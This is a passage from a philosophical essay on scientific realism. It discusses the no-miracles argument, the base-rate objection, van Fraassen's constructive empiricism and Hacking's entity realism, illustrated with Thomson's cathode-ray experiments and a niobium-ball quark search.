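Van Fraassen objected to Smart that the demand for explanation has no natural end. If electrons explain why the meters behave alike, someone can ask why all electrons have the same charge. The realist must either keep looking for deeper levels forever or accept an unexplained regularity somewhere, and van Fraassen would rather accept one among observable things. But an explanation can be worth having even if it leaves something unexplained. Smart argued that a few laws about particles account for many untidy facts about visible things, which leaves the realist with far fewer coincidences. The two sides disagree about whether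 that is a reason to believe in the particles or only a convenience.

### Science as a whole or one theory at a time

A global argument for realism starts from the success of science in general and concludes that its theories are approximately true. A local argument starts from evidence for a specific claim, such as Thomson's readings as evidence that cathode rays consist of charged particles. Peter Achinstein prefers local arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he examined Jean Perrin's 1908 case for molecules and concluded that only evidence about a particular entity can make a compelling case for it. In his view, general philosophical arguments cannot do this, even granting some assumptions favorable to realism.

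The physics of 1897 shows why this is sensible. Physicists had an excellent record by then, and they believed in the aether. An argument from the general success of physics would have supported the aether at least as well as it supported Thomson's newly proposed corpuscles. Only experiments on cathode rays could favour the corpuscles.

In *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*, Worrall doubts that there is any such thing as "science" whose success needs explaining. He knows of nothing in sociology or dietetics to suggest that their theories describe a hidden reality. Realists usually reply that they mean only mature sciences, and Worrall suggests calling a field mature once its fundamental theory has correctly predicted new types of phenomena. But then the global argument is only a collection of local ones. Smart himself thought it was for physicists to choose between theories of particles,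 just as it is for zoologists to decide that there are no unicorns.

### Inference to the best explanation

Both kinds of argument usually rely on inference to the best explanation, which grew out of what the American philosopher C. S. Peirce called abduction. In abduction, someone notices a surprising fact, sees that it would be unsurprising if a certain hypothesis were true, and so has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Realists think such reasoning can justify belief and not just suspicion, so they also require the hypothesis to explain the facts better than its rivals do. Peter Lipton added that even the best explanation must be good enough.

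The standard everyday example comes from van Fraassen, an opponent of realism. He hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet at midnight, his cheese disappears, and he concludes that there really is a mouse. Realists say that Thomson reasoned the same way. His rays bent in electric and magnetic fields and delivered negative charge to a collector, as a stream of negative particles would. There was little reason to expect this if the rays were a process in the aether.

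The fact that people readily infer that there is a mouse does not show that they follow a rule that would also lead them to believe in electrons. Mice are observable, so someone who only ever believes that the best explanation is right about everything observable will believe in the mouse too.

Norton has a different worry, that people count too many things as explanations. Forecasters explain a change in the weather by a "cold front", which is a deliberate simplification, while a fully accurate account might be too complicated to explain anything to anyone. A good explanation can therefore be false. Norton examined the standard scientific examples of inference to the best explanation and found that they did not depend on any special notion of explanation. In each case the favoured theory fitted the evidence, and its rival either conflicted with the evidence or needed more and more assumptions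 without independent support. Thomson's case fits this description well, because once he had bent the rays with an electric field, anyone who still thought they were a process in the aether needed an extra assumption to account for the bending.

### Predictions that nobody built in

Realists are most impressed when a theory correctly predicts something that nobody expected. Worrall's example is Augustin Fresnel's theory that light consists of waves in an elastic medium. Siméon Denis Poisson worked out that, if Fresnel was right, the centre of the shadow of a small opaque disc should be as bright as if the disc were not there. Most of Fresnel's peers thought this consequence refuted the theory. François Arago then did the experiment and found the white spot. (Worrall adds that the real history was less clear-cut.)

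Such predictions carry extra weight because theorists can adjust a theory until it fits the known data, whether or not it is anywhere near the truth. Fresnel could not have adjusted his theory to fit the white spot, because he did not suspect that it existed. On a strict standard, a prediction is novel only if nobody knew the result beforehand. Many philosophers accept a looser standard, on which a known result counts as long as the theorist did not use it to build the theory.

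Thomson's experiment produced results of both sorts. He calculated m/e from the shift of the glowing patch, so the fact that this value implies that shift is no evidence for particles, since any shift would have given him some value. But his calculation did not guarantee that he would get about the same value with hydrogen, with carbon dioxide and with a platinum cathode, so that agreement does support his case for particles.

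Worrall also argues that everyone relies on this kind of reasoning, including people who suspend judgement about electrons. In an example he takes from Henri Poincaré, Johannes Kepler noticed that the positions Tycho Brahe had recorded for a planet all lay on one ellipse. Kepler concluded that the planet followed that ellipse, rather than that Tycho had happened to look only when the planet was crossing it. Anyone who generalises from a limited number of observations dismisses similar coincidences. An opponent of realism therefore needs to explain why this reasoning becomes unreliable when the conclusion is about something unobservable.

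### How many theories were true to begin with

In 2000 Colin Howson argued that the miracle argument commits the base-rate fallacy, a well-known statistical mistake. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, explains the fallacy with a medical test. One person in a thousand has a disease. The test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of having the disease, because healthy people are so much more common that most positive results come from them. She may commit the fallacy by concluding that she is almost certainly ill.

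Now suppose that there are 1,000 candidate theories and that 1% of them are true. True theories always succeed, and 10% of false ones succeed as well. Then all 10 true theories succeed, and so do 99 of the 990 false ones. Of the 109 successful theories only 10 are true, which is about 9%. Writing T for "the theory is true" and S for "the theory succeeds", Bayes's theorem gives the same result:

P(T | S) = P(S | T)P(T) / [P(S | T)P(T) + P(S | ¬T)P(¬T)] = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099) ≈ 0.09.

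Success has made the theory nine times as likely to be true, so it is good evidence, but the theory is still probably false. If half of the candidates were true at the start, a successful theory would have a 91% chance of being true. The chance would be the same if only 1% were true but just one false theory in a thousand succeeded. This helps explain why realists care about novel predictions, which a false theory should seldom get right. But if only one candidate in 100,000 were true, a successful theory would have about a 1% chance of being true even with this stricter test. Realists can't simply assume a higher starting figure, because how often theories are true is what is in dispute.

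Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, replied that the objection treats theories as if they were drawn at random, which is not how scientists arrive at them. Devitt (2019), in *The "No-Miracles Argument" Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Fallacy*, replied that realists defend only a quite restricted group of current theories. Either point could mean that the starting figure is higher than critics of realism such as Howson would suppose, but neither establishes what it is.

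Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann found a way to estimate it. Their 2018 proposal, as Nyström explains it, begins with the share of tested theories in a field that have succeeded. Suppose that this share is 30% and that someone proposes a new theory in the field. If we know nothing else about the theory, we can put its chance of success at 30%. Let p be the probability that it is true. If true theories always succeed and 10% of false ones do, then

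0.30 = p + 0.10(1 − p),

which makes p about 22%. If the theory then passes its test, the probability that it is true rises to 0.222/0.30, or about 74%. In the example with 1,000 theories only 10.9% succeeded, so a record of 30% is a sign that the field contains more true theories than that. In general, a successful theory is more likely true than false if the field's success rate is at least about twice the success rate of false theories.

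Critics doubt that anyone can count the theories in a field or take a fair sample of them. Florian Boge also asked why the successes of old theories should raise our expectations of a new one. If a few weather forecasters in ancient Greece had done fairly well, we would not have to expect the same of another forecaster we knew nothing about. Nyström answers that if we know nothing that sets the new forecaster apart, the record of the others is our best guide, and that a critic who thinks a new theory is different should say how.

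Boge's other challenge concerns a field whose theories fall into ten groups that contradict one another. Only one group can contain true theories, so Boge puts the probability that a new theory is true at 10% at most, which conflicts with the 22% we just calculated. Nyström accepts the arithmetic and concludes that false theories in such a field must succeed more often than we assumed. So Dawid and Hartmann's argument is valid, but it depends on false theories rarely succeeding, and only the historical record can show whether that is so.

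Worrall (2012), in *Miracles and structural realism*, rejects the whole approach, arguing that the base-rate fallacy arises only when philosophers put the argument into an inappropriate form, and that the intuition behind it is untouched. He has a point, since it is hard to say what it would mean for 1% of all candidate theories to be true, or which candidates to count. But a patient who trusts her positive test is also following an intuition, and she is wrong whether or not she thinks in percentages. Howson (2013), in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, maintained that the argument is naturally probabilistic and that a recent attempt to save it had failed. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, agrees that a purely probabilistic version is unlikely to succeed, and considers whether realists would do better to treat the argument as an inference to the best explanation.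 That would not solve the problem, because a good explanation may still have been unlikely beforehand.

### Survivors of selection

Van Fraassen proposed in 1980 that the success of science has a simpler explanation. Theories compete in "a jungle red in tooth and claw", and scientists abandon those whose predictions fail. Current theories are successful for much the same reason that living species are well adapted, which is that the others died out.

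Selection explains why scientists hold successful theories, but not why any particular theory succeeds. If a rowing club admits only people who can swim, the rule explains why all its members can swim, but not why Anna, one of the members, can. She can swim because her father taught her. Alan Musgrave made this kind of objection in 1985, and Lyons notes that van Fraassen had already conceded the point in a footnote. Musgrave added that selection does not explain novel success. Even if physicists had chosen Fresnel's theory because it fitted all the facts they knew, that would not have made the white spot likely. Norton points out that selection and truth are not really competing explanations, since selection will favour theories that are right about hidden things if such theories tend to predict better.

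Musgrave's reply seems to me sufficient against van Fraassen's alternative, but the realist still has to show that truth would explain success. Lyons argues that it often would not. As Duhem saw, even a true theory yields predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, and if those are false, the predictions can be wrong. An approximately true theory is even less certain to succeed. Lyons imagines raising the charge of the electron by as little as a billionth and leaving the rest of present-day physics unchanged. The altered theory is extremely close to the original, but it implies that pieces of matter repel one another and that nothing like our universe could exist. A realist can answer that a theory must be close to the truth in the respects that matter, and that the balance between the charges of electrons and protons obviously matters. This is a fair answer, but it requires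 the realist to work out which errors are harmless for each theory, and a general argument from success cannot show this.

### The best of a bad lot

In 1989 van Fraassen raised a more serious problem for inference to the best explanation. Scientists can compare only the hypotheses that someone has thought of, and the winner may be merely "the best of a bad lot". Suppose that scientists have proposed only three rival hypotheses, with probabilities of 20%, 10% and 5%. The first is the best, but there is a 65% chance that none of them is true. To believe the winner, scientists must already have reason to think that the truth is probably among the hypotheses they are comparing.

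In a real example from physics, scientists once argued over whether light was a swarm of projectiles or a wave in a medium, and Duhem asked whether it had to be either. On present theories it is neither. Psillos took van Fraassen to mean that the truth is more likely to lie outside the available hypotheses than among them. Lyons thinks van Fraassen makes no such estimate and only asks realists to justify a step they usually take for granted. This reading makes the objection harder to dismiss, because realists can't answer it just by pointing out that van Fraassen has no evidence for pessimism.

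Realists often reply that scientists start with background knowledge that rules out most hypotheses. But much of that knowledge consists of other theories, and the same doubt applies to them. Realists can also say that striking novel predictions show that the hypotheses scientists considered were not all false, but this reply depends on how often false theories make such predictions.

Realists can answer van Fraassen's objection better by claiming less. Thomson's evidence supported the claim that cathode rays consist of negatively charged particles whose mass-to-charge ratio is far smaller than any ion's. Thomson and Fitzgerald disagreed about whether these particles were pieces of matter or structures in the aether, and later physicists described them with a quantum theory that nobody had imagined in 1897. All of these accounts are compatible with the claim. A hypothesis that claims less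 is compatible with more of the alternatives that nobody has imagined. This makes the objection much weaker but does not eliminate it, because no one can say how likely Thomson's results would have been if the rays had been something else that nobody had thought of.

The objection is also a problem for van Fraassen himself. The best available theory may be wrong about things people will observe tomorrow, because nobody has yet proposed the theory that is right about them. So someone who believes only that a theory is empirically adequate also assumes that the available theories are not a bad lot.

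### Realism without a general argument

Lyons concludes that none of the versions of realism he examines is tenable, not even the cautious claim that theories with novel successes are statistically likely to be approximately true. He relies partly on a list of false theories that made successful novel predictions. He also argues that every theory has rivals which say that things happen as the theory predicts except in certain situations. If nobody has yet examined those situations, the evidence fits the rival equally well. Lyons points out that some such rivals have turned out to be right. According to present-day physics, the planets move approximately as Kepler predicted, except when, for example, Jupiter comes near Saturn.

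But this example is about the visible positions of planets. We can construct the same sort of rival to any generalisation about observable things, such as that bread is nourishing. If such rivals make it unreasonable to believe in electrons, they also make it unreasonable to expect bread to nourish us. Norton accuses opponents of realism of this sort of exaggeration, in which they go from the fact that evidence is never conclusive to denying that it supports anything beyond direct experience.

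Norton nevertheless agrees with Lyons that the miracle argument fails as a general argument, because "success" and "explanation" are too vague to support it. He thinks it can work for an individual theory if we replace the talk of miracles with the actual evidence. His "small-r realism" is only the view that experience can give very strong support, though never certainty, to scientific claims, including those about unobservable things. The strength of the support varies by claim. The evidence that the universe is expanding is very strong, while no theory of quantum gravity has anything like the support of ordinary chemistry. Claims about observable things are not always safer than other claims, since the conservation of energy is far better supported than any report of a perpetual motion machine.

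Lyons still calls himself a realist, but only about what science aims at. He holds that scientists seek truths about unobservable things, but he does not claim that anyone can tell which truths they have found. Norton remarks of such views that people can aim at things they never achieve. Lyons's position therefore leaves open whether Thomson learned anything about electrons, while Norton's allows that he did if his evidence was good enough.

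Norton even leaves the question of whether to take a science's claims literally to be settled within that science, while most realists treat it as settled in advance. When a kilogram of water boils at 100°C, its entropy increases by about 6.05 kilojoules per kelvin. Measurements support this figure as strongly as anything in thermodynamics. But there is still no agreement on whether entropy is a real physical quantity like energy, a measure of information, or just a tool for predicting which way a process will go. Physicists can therefore have excellent evidence that a statement is true and still disagree about what it implies about the world.

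## Constructive empiricism: believing only what theories say about observable things

Physicists measure entropy and calculate with it, although they disagree about whether it is a real quantity. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that a person could treat electrons in much the same way, accepting a theory of them, working with it every day and defending it against rivals while believing only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that what it says about observable things is true. He named this view constructive empiricism because he thinks scientists construct models that fit observable things and need not discover anything unobservable.

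### Accepting a theory without believing all of it

Strictly speaking, constructive empiricism is a view about science, not a rule about what to believe. Van Fraassen holds that science aims at empirically adequate theories, and that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that the aim of science is whatever counts as success in it, which may differ from what individual scientists want. A chess player may want money, for example, but success in chess is checkmate. On this view, a physicist who believes in electrons is not making a mistake, but she believes more than physics requires.

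Accepting a theory also means committing to using it. A physicist who accepts the theory of electrons designs experiments with it, tries to fit new results into it, and answers students' questions by describing what electrons do. Van Fraassen thinks she can do all this without believing in electrons, much as a navigator can say that a star is rising without believing that the sky turns. When Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge, a realist would say that he discovered a fact about electrons, but van Fraassen says that he filled in a number atomic theory had left blank, by finding a regularity in observable things.

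If science can proceed in the same way without belief in electrons, suspending that belief has an obvious advantage. Every true theory is empirically adequate, but a false theory can be empirically adequate too. So, writing T for "the theory is true" and E for "the theory is empirically adequate",

P(T) ≤ P(E).

Whatever the evidence, someone who believes only E runs no greater risk of error than someone who believes T, and usually a smaller one. The realist's additional belief doesn't expose her to any additional test, since any observation that counted against T would also count against E. She gets a more satisfying picture of the world, but van Fraassen does not regard that as evidence for T. Isaac Newton's theory of gravitation explains the tides and Niels Bohr's theory of the atom explained the spectrum of hydrogen, but physicists now think both are false.

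A constructive empiricist who suspends judgement about electrons believes neither that they exist nor that they don't. Van Fraassen does not regard them as fictions, since that would mean believing that there are none. Like realists, he reads talk of electrons literally, rather than as meaningless or as a code for talk of glowing patches, so he doesn't need the test of meaning that the logical empiricists sought.

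It also means he doesn't need their division of scientific language into observational and theoretical words, which does not separate observable things from unobservable ones. Grover Maxwell, in *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962), pointed out that we could define molecules as particles of matter that are too small to see even with a microscope, move rapidly, often collide, and make up all gases. Every descriptive word in this definition applies to observable things, but molecules are unobservable. Van Fraassen (1976), in *To Save the Phenomena*, objected for a similar reason to restricting a theory to observational words. He said the result is only a "hobbled and hamstrung description" of everything the theory was about, including the unobservable parts.

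He proposed instead to describe a theory by its models, the structures it allows the world to have. Some parts of each model, its empirical substructures, stand for observable things. A theory is empirically adequate if it has at least one model whose empirical substructures match all the observable phenomena exactly. These include phenomena that nobody will ever observe, such as a meteorite striking a distant planet on the day of Socrates' trial.

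### Worlds that differ only in absolute velocity

Van Fraassen's best-known example of the gap between truth and empirical adequacy comes from Newton's mechanics. Newton believed in absolute space, so he thought that each body has an absolute velocity as well as velocities relative to other bodies. Suppose that bodies with masses mᵢ at positions xᵢ attract one another by gravity. Newton's laws then give, for each body,

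mᵢ d²xᵢ/dt² = Σⱼ Gmᵢmⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ)/|xⱼ − xᵢ|³,

where G is a constant and the sum runs over all the other bodies. Now imagine a second world in which every body has an extra constant velocity u, so that its position at time t is xᵢ + ut. The distances between bodies are the same as before, because the ut cancels, so the forces are the same. The accelerations are also the same, because adding a constant velocity does not change an acceleration. The second world therefore obeys Newton's laws just as well as the first.

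Newton supposed that the centre of gravity of the solar system is at rest. A rival theory could keep his laws but say that the centre is moving at 100 kilometres per second in some direction. At most one of these theories is true. But people can observe only how bodies move relative to one another, and these relative motions are the same in both theories, so if Newton's is empirically adequate, the rival is too. In van Fraassen's terms, absolute velocities belong to the models of Newton's theory but not to their empirical substructures.

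Philosophers often develop such cases into a general argument against realism, the argument from underdetermination. Maarten Van Dyck, in *Constructive Empiricism and the Argument from Underdetermination* (2007), states it with two premises. The first is that every theory has rivals with exactly the same observable consequences. The second is that all possible evidence supports such rivals equally, so they are equally believable. If both premises are true, belief in any one theory is arbitrary. A critic of realism can defend the first premise with a simple method for constructing a rival to any theory. For a theory of electrons, the rival is that everything observable happens just as it would if there were electrons, but there are none.

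The second premise is much weaker than it looks. It assumes that evidence supports a theory only if the theory implies it, and that every consequence of a theory supports the whole theory. The first assumption fails because 90 heads in 100 tosses of a coin support the claim that it will land heads next time, although that claim implies nothing about the earlier tosses. The second fails because "Anna has a dog and the moon is hollow" implies that Anna has a dog, but meeting the dog is no evidence about the moon.

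In 1991 Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin attacked the first premise as well. Scientists revise the auxiliary assumptions they use to derive predictions, and they invent new instruments. Two theories that agree about all the evidence available today may therefore disagree about later evidence. For example, if physicists discovered a particle whose decay rate increased with its speed through absolute space, they could use it to tell van Fraassen's Newtonian worlds apart.

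Van Fraassen has an answer to the point about instruments. He thinks a new instrument produces new observable things, such as images and readings, rather than making more of the world observable. An empirically adequate theory must be right about all of these, including those from instruments that nobody has invented, so whether two theories are empirically equivalent does not depend on today's equipment. Van Dyck describes another answer, which is to compare total theories, each consisting of a theory and all its auxiliary assumptions. If physicists replace an assumption, they have a new total theory, and the recipe yields a rival to that one too. If two theories that seemed equivalent turn out to differ in their observable predictions, physicists have learned that the theories were never equivalent.

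This guarantees that rivals exist, but only artificial ones. Laudan and Leplin are still right that physicists can rarely be sure that two seriously proposed theories will agree about all future evidence. The rivals that are certain to agree are made by keeping a theory's predictions and denying its claims about unobservable things, and there is usually little reason to believe that denial.

Van Dyck also argues that van Fraassen never used underdetermination to show that realists are irrational, although many philosophers think he did. Van Fraassen needed the Newtonian worlds only to show that someone can believe a theory empirically adequate without believing it true, and the example does show that. It gives much less support to doubts about electrons, because a realist can suspend judgement about absolute velocity and still believe in masses and forces. Physicists lose no predictions by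 giving up absolute velocities, whereas they would lose some by giving up electrons. As Robert DiSalle recounts, George Berkeley concluded in the eighteenth century that Newton's theory of motion did not need absolute space.

### Moons, microbes and windowpanes

Van Fraassen's view requires a distinction between observable and unobservable things. He counts Jupiter's moons as observable, since astronauts could see them from close up, but getting closer to a typical microbe would not make it visible to the naked eye. He says biologists who look into a microscope see an image, and they take a further step when they conclude that the image shows a living thing.

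In 2001 van Fraassen defended this view by comparing microscope images with reflections and rainbows. Someone who sees a tree reflected in a lake can also look at the tree itself. As she walks along the shore, she can check that the tree, its reflection and her own position stay in the right geometrical relation. A rainbow fails such checks. Everyone can photograph it, but people in different places locate it in different places, so there is no coloured arch in the sky. Nobody can carry out the check on a microbe without instruments, because nobody can look at the microbe and the image separately. Van Fraassen therefore thinks we can remain neutral about whether there is an object behind the image.

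Maxwell had argued nearly twenty years before *The Scientific Image* that nothing important could depend on the line between observable and unobservable things. He imagined a scientist called Jones who lived before there were microscopes. Jones noticed that some diseases spread by touch, as lice do, and guessed that tiny creatures, which he called "crobes", carried them. He persuaded people to avoid the sick and to heat or chemically treat whatever the sick had handled, and within ten years the death rate fell by 40 per cent. Philosophers objected that crobes were unobservable in principle. Some called them convenient fictions, and others said that a sentence about crobes on a cup was only shorthand for a claim about who would fall ill after touching it. Then someone invented the microscope, and biologists examined the crobes in detail. A few philosophers still insisted that the biologists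 were seeing only shadows or images.

Maxwell thought that electrons today are in many ways like crobes before the microscope. The story is a good argument against the philosophers who called crobes fictions, but van Fraassen would not have made their mistake. He could accept the theory, so he would have followed Jones's advice while leaving open whether crobes existed. It is harder to accept that he could still leave the question open after the microscope arrived.

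Maxwell also described a series of ways of looking at things, each only slightly different from the one before: through a vacuum, a windowpane, spectacles, binoculars, a weak microscope and a powerful one. It would be odd to say that a woman behind a closed window only infers that it is raining, but observes it once she opens the window. He found another series in chemistry, running from hydrogen molecules through proteins and viruses to diamonds and salt crystals. Chemists can regard a whole diamond as a single molecule, and anyone can see it. Maxwell asked whether we should say that the molecules in the middle of this series exist a little less than diamonds do.

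Maxwell then supposed that human senses might change, so that a mutant could see ultraviolet light or X-rays. Physicists might even discover particles that barely disturb electrons, and a drug that lets people use those particles to perceive electrons. He thought this extremely improbable, but not absurd. He concluded that the line between observable and unobservable things depends on our bodies, our knowledge and the instruments we happen to have, and that it has no bearing on what exists.

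Van Fraassen accepts that "observable" is vague, but argues that a vague word is still useful if it has clear cases on both sides. There is no precise moment when a child becomes an adult, but a five-year-old is not an adult. Likewise, a series of small steps connects looking through a windowpane to looking through a microscope, but this does not show that an electron is observable or that a table is not.

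Van Fraassen takes "observable" to mean observable by us, much as "edible" usually means edible by human beings. Grass is not edible, though cows eat it and our descendants might too. Paul Churchland objected in 1985 by imagining humanoids who are born with an electron microscope over the left eye and count viruses among the things they see. Van Fraassen replied that viruses become observable to us if we accept these humanoids as members of our community. Otherwise, he said, we can treat the humanoids as we treat any other reliable instrument.

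Van Fraassen also agrees with Maxwell that the line between observable and unobservable things has no significance for what exists. If there are electrons, they exist as fully as tables do. He uses the line only to say how much someone must believe when she accepts a theory, so Maxwell's arguments do not affect the main disagreement.

### Why eyesight should limit belief

It is still puzzling that belief should depend on the line between observable and unobservable things. Churchland pointed out that people can change their location but not their size. If they could change their size but not their location, a distant moon might be unobservable and a microbe observable, but this would be a fact about human beings and would not make the evidence for either any better or worse.

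Van Fraassen answered in 1985 that experience is our only legitimate source of information about the world, so the limits of experience should affect what we believe. He later gave up this defence. According to the draft book chapter *Constructive Empiricism* (2023), he wrote in 2007, under the label "My Mistake", that such slogans make no literal sense and cannot be the core of empiricism.

Another defence is that observing with instruments requires more assumptions. Martin Kusch argued in 2015 that understanding naked-eye observation requires only a theory of the eye, while understanding observation through a microscope also requires a theory of the instrument. This is true, but more theory does not always mean less reliability. A thermometer relies on more theory than a hand on the forehead and is much better at detecting a fever. The draft chapter gives the example of migratory birds,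 which sense the earth's magnetic field. If people acquired this sense, constructive empiricists could believe in the field, although we may already learn more about it from compasses and other instruments than we would from the birds' sense. Ahmed (2025), in *The epistemological status of the direct and indirect observation distinction*, likewise questions the common belief among scientists that direct observation is always more trustworthy.

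Nobody has ever seen a living dinosaur, but dinosaurs count as observable because anyone who had been there could have seen them. So a constructive empiricist can believe in dinosaurs on the evidence of fossils while suspending judgement about bacteria, which biologists photograph and grow in dishes. The evidence for dinosaurs is very good, but hardly better than the evidence for bacteria. If belief should follow the strength of the evidence, constructive empiricists are wrong to draw the line at what is observable.

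### Observable or merely observed

Believing in dinosaurs also goes beyond anything anyone has observed, and so does believing that a theory is empirically adequate. Gideon Rosen raised this problem in 1994. All the evidence to date fits the claim that a theory is right about everything observable, but it also fits the weaker claim that the theory is right about everything people have observed so far. Someone who recommends constructive empiricism because it is modest therefore seems to have a reason to choose something even more modest. One such view, which Peter Railton had called manifestationalism, is that science aims only at theories that are right about whatever people actually observe, whether in the past, present or future.

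Rosen answered with a story about an archaeologist whose theory of Etruscan urns fits every urn found so far. Only one site remains unexplored, and she alone may dig there, but she could also destroy it. If manifestationalism were right, destroying the site would guarantee her theory's success, because nobody could ever observe an urn that conflicted with it. Destroying it would gain her nothing if constructive empiricism is right, since her theory has to be right about buried urns whether or not anyone digs them up. Van Fraassen and Bradley Monton adopted this answer in 2003 and described constructive empiricism as a balance between modesty and making sense of scientific practice. It requires less belief than realism but, unlike manifestationalism, can explain why good scientists look for new evidence.

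Finnur Dellsén, in *Expanding the Empirical Realm* (2024), turned this reasoning against constructive empiricism. Suppose that scientists could admit to their community some beings who perceive electromagnetic fields as easily as we see light. More of the world would then be observable, and a theory that had been right about everything observable might be wrong about some of the additions. Let E₁ mean that the theory is right about everything observable now, and E₂ that it is right about all this and the additions as well. Since E₂ implies E₁,

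P(E₂) ≤ P(E₁).

So scientists who wanted their theory to be empirically adequate would have some reason to keep the newcomers out, but scientists who wanted it to be true would not, because the newcomers' senses don't affect whether it is true. Real scientists show no sign of this worry and are glad to improve their powers of observation. Dellsén thinks this counts in favour of realism, though he is not sure the problem is serious.

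In a reply also from 2024, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Fraassen says that science can have aims besides empirical adequacy, such as theories of greater scope, and that these give scientists a reason to extend their senses. Dellsén had anticipated this sort of answer. He objected that realists can explain why scientists should want to observe more, since it helps them learn the truth about previously unobservable things, while constructive empiricists have to add the aim without explaining it.

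Van Fraassen's other point is stronger. If the original scientists can duplicate the newcomers' reports with instruments, their theory already had to account for the instrument readings, so admitting the newcomers adds no risk. Reports that agree with the theory add no risk either. The only risky reports are those that conflict with the theory and that no instrument can confirm, and van Fraassen thinks the original scientists could reasonably decline to count these as observations. Dellsén's own example would involve little risk, because instruments already detect electromagnetic fields.

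Gava (2024), in a reply also called *Expanding the Empirical Realm*, argues that Dellsén overlooks how little scientists know. Nobody can ever tell that a theory is empirically adequate, so nobody has a known success to protect. Realists keep testing a theory even though it might already be true, and constructive empiricists have no more reason to stop. But ignorance does not remove the problem entirely, since a person can have a reason not to lower a probability without knowing what that probability is. Gava is more convincing about instruments. A theory of how hornets fly must fit a microscope image of a hornet's wing, whether we say that the researcher observed the wing or only the image. Dellsén's argument therefore applies to few real cases. Gava also suggests avoiding it by requiring a theory to be right about whatever is observable to the community at any time, so that the standard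 never changes.

### What rationality permits

Rosen's example of the archaeologist helps to show what science aims at, but not why anyone should believe a theory's predictions about urns that nobody has dug up. Van Fraassen admits that this belief is a risk, but he denies that a person who takes it must also take the larger risk of believing in electrons, because it is no principle of epistemology that "one might as well hang for a sheep as for a lamb". He is right at least that willingness to take a small risk is not in itself a reason to take a bigger one.

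But it would also be safer to believe only what people have already observed, and safest of all to believe only truths of logic. Van Fraassen is a voluntarist about belief, so he thinks rationality permits us to stop at empirical adequacy but does not require it. In 1989 he called rationality "only bridled irrationality". On his view, any beliefs are rational if they are consistent and coherent with one another, so one person may rationally believe in electrons while another suspends judgement. Van Dyck finds the beginnings of this view in *The Scientific Image*, which denied that epistemology can force us to accept conclusions that go beyond our evidence.

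Voluntarism makes van Fraassen's position consistent, but it leaves him unable to object to the realist's belief as such. He can say that an empiricist disdains the realist's reasons, but not that a realist who has them is irrational. Voluntarism also permits too much. Suppose two people have the same long record of bread nourishing those who ate it. One expects tomorrow's loaf to nourish her, and the other expects it to poison her. If each has coherent beliefs, the voluntarist must call both rational. The draft chapter on constructive empiricism concludes that the view rests on a deep scepticism about learning from experience, and criticises it for offering no guide to which theories deserve acceptance.

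Most people, including most scientists, think the record gives the first person much better reason for her belief. If they are right, evidence can support claims about things no one has observed. A constructive empiricist who accepts this support for claims about tomorrow's bread but not for claims about Thomson's particles needs a reason to think Thomson's evidence was weaker, and the limits of human eyesight are not such a reason.

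## Entity realism: believing in what experimenters can manipulate

Van Fraassen and his realist opponents mostly argue about what a successful theory gives us reason to believe. Ian Hacking thought such arguments would never be conclusive and that philosophers should pay more attention to experiments. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he defended entity realism by arguing that what experimenters can manipulate is real, even if their theories about it are wrong. Hilary Putnam, reviewing the book for the London Review of Books, recounted that Hacking had "never thought twice" about scientific realism until a friend told him about an experiment at Stanford University.

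### Spraying a niobium ball

The Stanford physicists were looking for a free quark. On the standard theory, protons and neutrons consist of quarks, whose charges are one third or two thirds the size of the electron's, but nobody had found a quark on its own. As Physics Today reported in *Quark search gets help from Millikan* (1971), William Fairbank and Arthur Hebard were repeating Robert Millikan's experiment on the electron's charge, using a superconducting niobium ball instead of an oil drop. The ball weighed 7 × 10⁻⁵ grams, over two million times as much as a typical drop, and the chance of finding a free quark rises in proportion to the mass.

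Ordinary objects carry charge only in whole multiples of e, the size of the electron's charge. The charge on the ball is therefore

q = ne + r,

where n is a whole number, and r is zero unless the ball contains something with a fractional charge, in which case r could be e/3 or −e/3. Adding an electron lowers q by exactly e, so it changes n but leaves r as it was. The physicists changed the charge step by step and watched it go from negative to positive. An ordinary ball passes through zero on the way. A ball with r = e/3 jumps from −2e/3 to e/3 and is never neutral.

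Hacking asked how they changed the charge. His friend said they sprayed the ball with positrons, the positively charged counterparts of electrons, to raise the charge, and with electrons to lower it. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real".

The search itself was less successful. Fairbank, Hebard and George LaRue announced that they had found fractional charges on two balls, as Physics Today reported in *Stanford group shows apparent evidence for quarks* (1977). Milner (1985) then searched samples of niobium and tungsten and saw a few candidates, but they could also have been improbable events involving whole charges. He reported only upper limits, the loosest being one fractionally charged particle per 10¹⁶ atoms. If the Stanford group was wrong about quarks, that is no reason to doubt electrons, which were among the tools used to test the quark hypothesis.

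### From tools to beliefs

Electrons were once a hypothesis too, and Thomson bent cathode rays to find out what the rays were, not to study something else with them. Hacking thought it had been sensible to doubt that atoms existed in the nineteenth century, when the evidence was indirect. By the 1970s, however, physicists were building devices that fired electrons with mostly aligned spins to study the weak nuclear force. They relied on facts about electrons to design these devices, and did not run them to find out whether electrons exist. Hacking said that to infer the existence of electrons from the devices' success "gets the time-order wrong".

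If Hacking's argument is not an inference from success, it is hard to say what it is. Miller, in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, finds five possible readings. On one, Hacking offers a narrower miracle argument, that it would be a miracle if physicists could use electrons so reliably to study other things and electrons did not exist. Hacking distrusted explanation as a guide to truth, but Miller points out that he was objecting to inferences from how well electrons explain phenomena. Someone can share that distrust and still think that the existence of electrons best explains why experimenters succeed. This version has an advantage over the general miracle argument, because physicists once explained a great deal with the aether but never learned to use it as a tool.

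Hacking's argument would not persuade van Fraassen, who could say that the physicists operated some apparatus and saw the ball behave differently. Calling this "spraying electrons" already assumes that electrons exist. Sidzińska, in *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism*, answers such objections by reading Hacking as a follower of the American pragmatist John Dewey, who rejected the idea that knowledge means representing the world accurately. That may be the right way to read Hacking, but it offers little to someone who wants to know whether our beliefs about electrons are accurate.

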